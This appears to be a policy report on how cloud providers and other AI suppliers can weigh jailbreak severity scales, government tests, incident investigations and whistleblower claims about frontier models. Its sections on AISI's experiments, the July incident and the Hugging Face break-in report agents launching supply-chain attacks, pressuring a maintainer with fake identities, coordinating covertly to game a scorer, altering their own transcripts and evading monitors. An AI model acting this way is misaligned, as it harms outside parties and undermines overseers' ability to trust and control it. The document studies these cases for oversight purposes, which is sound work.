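Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute over its own model, and its named partners, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell that model through their clouds. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale owned by the companies being evaluated will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor rating its own flaws. Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The objection is sound, although he has a stake in the answer as a founding member of that OWASP project.

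Despite the rule against lowering a level, a developer can get a low rating by choosing a list of "existing tools" that reduces the measured capability gain to zero. It might include an expensive model that few criminals can use, or count a rival model as equal because it succeeded once in fifty attempts. Suppliers should therefore insist that someone other than the developer choose the comparison tools and publish the success rates.

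Comparing models with their rivals can also miss a growing danger across the industry, because each gain looks small. Suppose each new model finds 20% more flaws than the best one already on sale, and assessors treat 20% as no real gain. After ten such releases, the newest model would find about six times as many flaws as the original, yet a jailbreak of any of the ten would have scored zero.

Poor safeguards at one company can also lower another company's scores. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one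 cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

FAR.AI measured whether attacks got past the safeguards, not whether the answers went beyond what existing tools could provide. If a jailbroken Grok could do everything that a jailbroken Fable 5 could, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 would provide no capability gain. The developers of Grok and Gemini could even use each other's models as an excuse, since an attacker stopped at one could go to the other.

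A score of zero may still be right for a supplier deciding whether to restrict a single model, because the restriction would achieve little, but it is a bad measure of the danger to the public. Some developers' thresholds avoid this problem by using a fixed baseline. According to METR, OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the harm with what it would expect without generative AI. A severity scale could report a model's gain over today's tools and its gain over those of a fixed year. Suppliers could use the first figure to choose a restriction, and regulators could use the second to judge whether the industry as a whole needed stricter rules.

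### Later versions and alternatives

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, later released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two proposals strikingly similar. Both cover only cyber misuse and use four axes, but the forum's scores each axis from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and breadth as severity, and ease of deployment and discovery as likelihood.

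Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain in the new version sets both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. That should reduce the jump in Anthropic's draft when the gain goes from 0 to 1. The forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful and is a matter for ordinary security practice. But it keeps the moving baseline, and explicitly counts black-market services and models with weaker safeguards as alternatives.

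A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain, a 3, if the model can then attack about as well as it could with no safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a mediocre model would seem to meet that definition and also the one for zero, because better tools exist. The forum presumably means the zero to take priority. It was taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then, so it is too early for a supplier to write these scores into a contract.

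Neither version takes much account of where people use the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can control a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could be a nuisance in the first and a disaster in the second. The newsletter also warns against repeating the mistake made with CVSS, which organisations used for years to decide which software flaws to fix first. It cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, because a severity score doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Before acting on a high rating, a supplier should look for signs of real attacks and check whether an easier fix is available. Two CJS-3 jailbreaks could justify different restrictions if the developer can block one immediately but has no fix for the other.

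A jailbreak's breadth may deserve less weight than it gets. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk fields. It cites the Fable 5 order, which shows that officials took a narrow jailbreak seriously, but not that they were right to. The general point is stronger than that example, since few suppliers would want to ignore a technique that only helped people attack water-treatment plants.

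CNAS published a different proposal on 26 June, before Anthropic's full draft. It too has four axes:

- universality, which is how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on
- depth, which is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task
- unlocks, which is how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is
- diffusion, which is how many people can obtain or reproduce it

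Universality and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, but the CNAS proposal covers more than hacking, so an assessor could use it for a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon. Depth is a useful addition because getting an agent to work through an attack for hours is much more alarming than getting one forbidden answer. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 reported that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

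CNAS proposes that government bodies reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and run it on other companies' models. Trying variants helps assess whether a more serious jailbreak was close, as the officials feared. The CJS scale handles that question poorly. If assessors had made a hundred small changes to Amazon's prompt and still got only trivial flaws, officials would have had less reason to worry.

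The proposal also lists responses in rough order of strength: patching the jailbreak, repairing the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities, and ending public access. But it has no numerical scores and doesn't specify which combination of ratings calls for which response, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether to shut a model down.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

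Developers also set capability thresholds for whole models. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and must have safeguards during development too.

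In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. For a supplier, such an announcement largely settles whether the capability exists. A developer has little reason to invite extra scrutiny by inventing a danger, though it may like to advertise its model's power.

The announcement alone is a reason to check OpenAI's safeguards, not to cut off the company. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger protection at the Critical level, and most other frameworks use their thresholds similarly. Amazon's framework, for example, requires the company's own development team to apply safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Meta's framework provides for stopping development only if the company cannot reduce a critical risk.

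Because the Critical level requires safeguards during development, the check should cover development as well as the product on sale. A cloud provider could ask who inside OpenAI can use the unrestricted model, whether its agents can reach the internet and which outsiders have tested the controls. If OpenAI could not show that it had the safeguards its framework requires, the provider would have evidence of a broken commitment in addition to OpenAI's admission of a dangerous capability. Together, these could justify suspending the model or withholding computing power for its successor, though neither would be enough alone.

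A supplier that restricted every model whose developer declared that it had crossed a risk threshold would mostly penalise honest developers. A rival could avoid the restriction by setting its threshold higher, or by defining it so vaguely that no result clearly met it. METR's comparison shows that developers have wide latitude in how they define thresholds. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to sort models into four levels of risk. Thresholds also go out of date because an advanced hacking ability may become commonplace in defensive work, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

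Suppliers could avoid depending on each developer's definitions by applying one threshold to all their customers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia could start from the frameworks they have already published for their own models, but they would then have to meet the same standard themselves. In METR's comparison, Amazon's framework included conditions for halting the deployment of a model but none for halting its development, so Amazon would struggle to justify making a customer stop a training run when it had never promised to stop its own.

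## What government evaluators, outside testers and whistleblowers can establish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can ask OpenAI to switch off a model's safeguards for a test, which an independent researcher usually can't do. An OpenAI engineer may know about a cancelled test that neither AISI nor the researcher would hear about. A supplier can check some of what these people tell it, but often not the most important part.

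### AISI's simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 AISI, the British government's testing body, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, an experiment on whether the model attacks people it has no permission to attack. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the model with its cyber classifiers off and could read its full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

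The researchers generated 100 scenarios in which Astra had to solve a hard hacking exercise on a specified network. Most began partway through, with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated every computer, website and person that Astra contacted. The researchers ran each scenario five times, and AI graders classified Astra's behaviour using instructions that the researchers had checked against their own judgement.

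AISI tested whether Astra would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software the target uses. In a typical severe run, Astra found that the target relied on an open-source program, wrote malicious code for it, created a fake account and submitted the change to the program's maintainer for approval. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, though it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

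AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. The comparison between models is more informative because they faced the same kind of provocation.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the most severe attacks. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it carried out the most severe attack in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate with the added sentence could plausibly be between about 2% and 20%.

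In those ten scenarios Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Astra sometimes spotted the simulation and gave this as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over earlier models, but they can't say how much. Some of the errors Astra pointed out didn't exist. In one run, it called a string fake because it had 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. Astra also attacked some targets it had earlier described as probably real, so spotting the simulation can't be the whole explanation.

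OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, calls Astra better aligned than Sol. It reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI sampled everyday work while AISI studied an agent that had run out of legitimate options. A supplier should give more weight to AISI's result if its customers leave agents running unattended on hard security tasks, and to OpenAI's if they mostly use the model to write code under supervision.

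A cloud provider that sells the model could check part of this itself. The paper prints five of the starting scenarios, and the testing tool, Petri, has a public version. The provider could run similar scenarios on the product customers get, with its safeguards on, which would address a question that AISI's experiment left open. The provider would probably have to judge the model by its actions, because developers seldom show customers the raw chain of thought.

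### What a test without safeguards says about the product

AISI turned the classifiers off to learn what the model itself would do. Souly and colleagues write that the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The risk in the finished product is, roughly:

rate of attempted attacks × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

A rate of 29.2% would fall to 0.3% if the safeguards missed one attempt in 100, and to 5.8% if they missed one in five. AISI measured only the rate of attempts, so a supplier should ask OpenAI what share its safeguards miss, measured on AISI's scenarios. A figure from ordinary traffic could be too low, because a model that is hiding an attack may be harder to catch. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra controls what appears in its chain of thought better than Sol does, and that Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed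 it to.

OpenAI, too, tests its layers of protection separately. It ran the jailbreak tests in its system card on the main model without the production classifiers, and it acknowledges in the card that these tests measure only one layer. Nobody outside the company can combine the published figures into a failure rate for the whole product.

For some decisions, the result without safeguards is the relevant one. A thief who copied the weights would run the model without OpenAI's classifiers, and a careless team inside OpenAI might do the same. AISI's figure therefore applies more directly when a cloud provider is deciding how tightly to guard the machines, or an insurer is deciding whether to demand better security, than when a provider is deciding whether to withdraw the public version.

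AISI's most recent major result, reported in December 2026, comes with even more conditions. Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

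But AISI had again disabled the safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach the protected internal systems directly, although AISI had meant them to break into the network's external machines first. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards.

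Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's design. Peter Haigh of the centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so a supplier can't work out that gain in capability from the result either.

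Haigh also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reach a similar level during 2027, because AISI finds them four to six months behind the best closed ones. A supplier that restricted Astra over this result would therefore give defenders some months to prepare. That could still be very valuable, but the restriction would prevent less of the harm as comparable models appeared.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first trends report in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the trends report was not intended to make policy recommendations, so a supplier that acts on an AISI figure can't claim that AISI advised it to.

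### When the test does the damage

AISI's own testing went wrong two months before the Astra paper. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge over 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

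In the worst incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but acknowledged that several cases came close. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within about an hour.

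Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). One agent left accounts and messages on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent tests and these rates are less reliable than they look.

AISI's instructions were partly to blame, because in some runs they wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. OpenAI says in its account of the incident that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

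The incident still adds to the evidence from the later experiment, which AISI modelled partly on it. The maintainer in July was a real person, whereas a sceptic can dismiss the simulated attacks as a model playing along with a game. A supplier can also confirm parts of the account without trusting AISI or Anthropic, because GitHub found that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. AISI had little reason to exaggerate an episode that embarrassed it.

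Rule-breaking in a test is much weaker evidence. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least occasionally, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of them. If all models cheat, a report that one of them cheated barely changes the odds that it is unusually dangerous. Whoever reports it has to show that the model cheated more often than others or did something worse.

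Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic traced four incidents to tests built by one evaluation partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged in a first scan of its records and found no other cases as serious.

Asking for another test is therefore not always a cheap and harmless first step. A supplier that commissions one should find out who controls the network, whether the agent can reach outside systems and who can stop the agent at night. AISI changed its practice and ran Zero Energy without internet access.

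### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports and promotes American industry. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

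Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Critics replied that the evaluation served trade policy. The open-model developer Eric Hartford argued that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code and had portrayed the ordinary weaknesses of an openly published model as a security threat.

The critics have a point about the choice of subject and the way the department announced the findings. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told CAISI to examine Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party talking points. But CAISI's motives don't determine whether the 94% figure is right. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can jailbreak the same model and count the refusals. A cloud provider that hosts DeepSeek could do this within days and also test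 whether its own filters lower the figure.

In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI's summary, the model trails the leading closed American models in hacking ability. British participation makes the finding more credible because Britain has less at stake in American trade policy, although the joint assessment is still only one test. In separate work, AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. An official could cite these results either to promote an American lead or to warn that it is shrinking.

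Suppliers can verify findings about open-weight models more easily than almost any others, but they can do little in response. Once people have downloaded a model, a cloud provider that stops hosting it prevents very little misuse. Restrictions on closed models can work, but the findings are harder to verify because outsiders depend on whoever had access. For Fable 5, the public has only Anthropic's description of what CAISI concluded.

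### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best example so far of outsiders reconstructing an incident from a developer's records.

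Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave messages by creating folders in its cache. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

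Many of the agents involved had been struggling with tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answers, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not built that check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

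OpenAI originally reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. Why they broke in matters to a supplier that wants to know whether the attack could happen again. OpenAI could hide the answers better if the agents were after them, but if they were trying to deceive a scorer, the same thing could happen in any test or training run that contains impossible tasks.

METR could not have found this from outside, and it accepted several conditions in return for access. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded both the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to fix the problem. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the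 report.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. It also admits that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its findings. Few investigators are so open about this pressure, and a supplier should assume that others feel it too.

There were too many records for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls often unreliable. Some of OpenAI's agents had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such alterations, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but it may have missed others.

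Investigators could check an agent's transcript against a supplier's own logs. A cloud provider's network records, or Hugging Face's server logs, show which machines connected and when, and an agent that can edit its own transcript can't normally edit another company's logs. If the transcript and the logs don't match, investigators can examine the discrepancies.

METR's first visit to OpenAI lasted only two days. After METR said that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a fuller set. A supplier that asks a developer to admit an investigator should also ask for a right to return, because an investigator who visits once could easily miss what the developer didn't think to provide.

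### Testing on the developer's terms

Most outside testers can use only the public product, under terms of service that often forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that such terms discourage honest research because testers risk losing their accounts or being sued. They asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Some developers run programmes that permit such research, but they choose who takes part and can require secrecy.

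A tester with only public access can prove that a jailbreak currently works, and a supplier can confirm it by entering the same prompts. The tester usually can't tell whether the developer noticed the attack and would soon have closed the account. The tester also can't see what the model would have done if a classifier hadn't stopped it. A correct result may become impossible to reproduce once the developer changes the model, so a supplier should ask for dated logs.

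Testers invited by a developer see more than uninvited ones, but they have a reason to soften their findings because they want to be invited back. A security firm that publishes under its own name also has a reason to overstate its findings, because alarming discoveries bring in customers. These pressures may partly cancel out, but a supplier cannot know by how much.

It is safer to look at what the tester measured. Irregular is a private company that tests models' hacking abilities. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws in real software. But Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones. Anyone who had read only about Zero Energy might have thought that no target was safe. The two tests posed different problems, and Irregular's harder challenges could require an attacker to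 discover a new flaw in real software. A finding that rests on one benchmark should be reported alongside the model's results on others.

According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developer's own investigation. Suppliers could seek this in their contracts without judging any particular model.

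### What whistleblower laws protect

An employee can know things no test would reveal, for example that managers saw a bad result and released the model anyway. The law affects whom she can safely tell.

California's SB 53 gives its special protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would qualify, but a salesman who overheard her probably would not. She must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

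- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- that the developer has violated SB 53

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A whistleblower doesn't have to prove that the danger is real, and she keeps her protection if she is mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable.

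The statute protects an employee who reports a problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If the company punishes her and she sues, she must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the disclosure.

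The list doesn't include cloud providers or insurers. California's older whistleblower law, which covers employees in general, protects reports of suspected lawbreaking made to the government or within the company. It doesn't mention suppliers either.

European law protects more people. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. To be protected, they must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. They can report within the company or to a public authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a reporting tool in November 2025.

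The directive also protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that failed to take appropriate action in time, generally within three months. It protects people who go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that the authority would not deal with the problem. A private email to Amazon is neither an official report nor a public disclosure, so the directive apparently does not protect it. An engineer in Berlin could therefore be safer giving her documents to a newspaper than to Amazon, the one company able to switch the model off.

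British law is more flexible and can protect a worker who tells almost anyone, provided that she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and has a good reason for not using the normal channels, such as that her employer would destroy the evidence. A tribunal then decides whether it was reasonable to tell that particular person. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures. A worker at a London laboratory who told a cloud provider about an imminent danger would have a decent argument for protection, but she might not win.

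People who send test results to a cloud provider also risk liability under American trade-secret law. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this immunity doesn't cover disclosures to a cloud provider. The provider could also face a claim if it knew that the sender was breaching a duty of confidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be especially exposed because they compete with the developers they serve.

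For these reasons, suppliers will probably hear from whistleblowers mostly through officials or journalists. An employee who wants a supplier to act would be wise to see a lawyer first and then go to the Attorney General or the AI Office, though neither has to pass the warning on to the supplier.

### How often insiders are right

There are no public statistics on whistleblowers at AI developers. The closest are from NAVEX, which runs internal reporting hotlines for thousands of employers. In its recent annual surveys, the typical employer found that a little over 40% of the reports it investigated were at least partly true. The share was lower for anonymous reports than for signed ones.

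Those figures are a poor guide to reports about AI. More than half of them concern matters such as harassment or unfair treatment, which an employer's personnel department knows how to investigate. Employers also judge the complaints against themselves and may dismiss some that are true. But an engineer who risks her career over a safety test has probably thought harder before reporting than someone who uses a hotline to complain about a rude colleague.

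Still, 40% is a sensible starting point, and far above the 1% that the earlier examples assumed for warnings in general. But it is the chance that the employee's claim is true, and the chance that the model is dangerous is lower. If 40% of claims about skipped tests are true, and one skipped test in ten would have revealed a real danger, the chance of a real danger is 4%. That is the threshold for suspending a model in the earlier example with a possible $10 billion loss. The supplier shouldn't suspend it yet, though, because somebody can run the missing test, and the result will move the probability well above or below 4%.

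A supplier also shouldn't assume that a developer with many internal complaints is worse than one with few, because employees who don't complain may be afraid to. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies whose staff used their hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines.

### Microsoft checks its own records

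On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The journalists drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and from Israeli intelligence. Nine days later Microsoft announced a review by an outside law firm.

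Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that year. In May it reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The Guardian's story gave it more specific things to look for: a particular unit, a type of data and a data centre in the Netherlands.

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Microsoft did not listen to the recordings because it had promised its customers privacy. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the reviewers had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft switched off certain services to a unit within the ministry, citing its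 rule against mass surveillance of civilians, and kept the rest of its contracts.

Storage records show how much data a customer keeps and where, but not whether the data consists of phone calls. The leaks described the contents, which Microsoft could not see, and Microsoft's records confirmed details that the sources would have had trouble inventing. Though incomplete, this evidence was enough for a narrow restriction under an existing rule, and the ministry doesn't seem to have offered a harmless explanation.

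A cloud provider could treat a leak about an AI developer in the same way. If an engineer claimed that her company had secretly trained a large model in March, the provider's bills for that month would support or undermine her claim. They would probably not help the provider check a claim that the company had skipped a safety test.

The check took seven weeks, which was too long. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first story, and that the newspaper's sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped its services from supporting the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued.

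### What each can prove, and which pairs help

The table compares the four kinds of evidence. It separates testers who use the public product from investigators whom a developer lets in.

| Source | Can show alone | Usually cannot show | What a supplier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | What a model does in a controlled test, even without safeguards | How often the finished product does it | Similar scenarios on the product as sold |
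| Tester with public access | That a weakness exists in the product now | What hidden safeguards would have caught | The same prompts |
| Investigator with the developer's records | How an incident unfolded, and often why | Anything outside the agreed scope | Its own logs and the victim's |
| Whistleblower | What managers knew and decided | Whether the model is dangerous | Bills, usage records and the developer's reply |

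A whistleblower and a tester are the strongest pair of sources. The whistleblower can say which test the company skipped or which result it hid, so the tester knows what to check. If the tester then gets the same bad result, the supplier has evidence about both the model and the managers' conduct.

A government evaluator and a tester with public access can also complement each other. AISI can report how often a model attempts an attack with its classifiers off, and the tester can measure how many such attempts get through with them on. Both figures are needed for a rough estimate of the product's risk. The tester needs to use AISI's scenarios so that both figures cover the same attacks.

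Records that the developer doesn't control strengthen an investigator's account the most. METR could read the agents' reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts, and Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers. A second investigator working from the same transcripts would add less, since any alterations that fooled METR might go unnoticed again.

Some reports that seem to corroborate each other come from a single source. If a newspaper, an official and a rival company all repeat one employee's claim, the supplier should ask each of them what they saw for themselves before counting them as separate sources.

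## Who could certify a finding

Suppose the security firm that found the hospital jailbreak sends its logs to a cloud provider, and the provider wants confirmation before it suspends the model. The provider would need to know whether the logs are real, whether the attack works reliably, whether it gives attackers anything new, and whether suspension is the right response even if the firm is right about the danger. No public body appears to have the job of answering these questions for a supplier.

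### Four tasks for a certifier

To authenticate the evidence, a certifier checks that it is what the sender claims. The certifier could compare the firm's logs with the developer's records of the same account, which should show the same prompts at the same times. This might take only hours if the developer cooperates. Authenticating a whistleblower's documents may be most of the certifier's work, because there may be no test to repeat.

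Repeating the test requires access to the same version of the model and enough skill to notice the first tester's mistakes. Grading the severity requires wider knowledge. Anthropic's jailbreak scale, for example, requires an assessor to know what other models and ordinary hacking tools can do, so a laboratory that had tested only one company's models would grade badly.

Recommending a restriction requires facts that testing the model cannot provide. A laboratory that reproduced the hospital attack would not know how many other hospitals used the model to repair their software, or whether attackers could reach the model through another cloud provider. The supplier needs both facts to work out how much harm a suspension would cause and how much it would prevent.

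One body could do all four tasks faster than four bodies working in turn. Splitting the work can also leave real dangers unconfirmed. If each of four bodies confirmed 90% of the real dangers that reached it, and they made their mistakes independently, only 66% would be confirmed by all four.

A body that both grades the evidence and imposes the restriction has nobody to catch its errors, and it can adjust the grade to suit a restriction it already wants. The Commerce Department was close to this position in the Fable 5 dispute, because it included both CAISI's testers and the officials who imposed the export controls.

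A sensible compromise is for one body to authenticate, repeat and grade findings, while a separate team chooses the tools for comparison. The supplier would then choose the restriction, unless a regulator had the power to do so. CNAS proposes a similar division for the US government. CAISI and the NSA would assess reported jailbreaks and decide when to disclose them publicly, while other officials would choose the response. They would share information across the government, but the proposal doesn't mention suppliers, so a cloud provider might learn of a confirmed jailbreak only when it became public.

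### AISI, CAISI and the executive order

AISI can run tests that few others can, but it does not certify models. The British government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, says that the institute is not a regulator and that its evaluations are not meant to designate any system as safe. AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model and relies on agreements with developers. It also chooses its own projects, so it might not take up a supplier's request to check a finding.

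CAISI is similarly limited. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and does not regulate companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which CAISI tests major developers' models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The public knows CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic's paraphrase, which a supplier can't rely on as certification.

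Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives federal testers a larger role. It gave agencies including the Treasury, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Developers would work with the government to decide whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model", then give officials early access. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the NSA would run classified benchmarks.

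Classification makes these benchmarks nearly useless to most suppliers. If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations, it could perhaps brief an Amazon executive with a security clearance, but Amazon could hardly cite the result in a letter suspending the developer's service. The benchmarks also measure models before release, while outsiders' findings often concern weaknesses that appear afterwards.

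The order does provide for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) of Latham & Watkins. Anthropic has promised to take part in it, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to give them its new safeguards to test. Under these promises, information goes to the government, which would have to pass it on before a supplier could use it.

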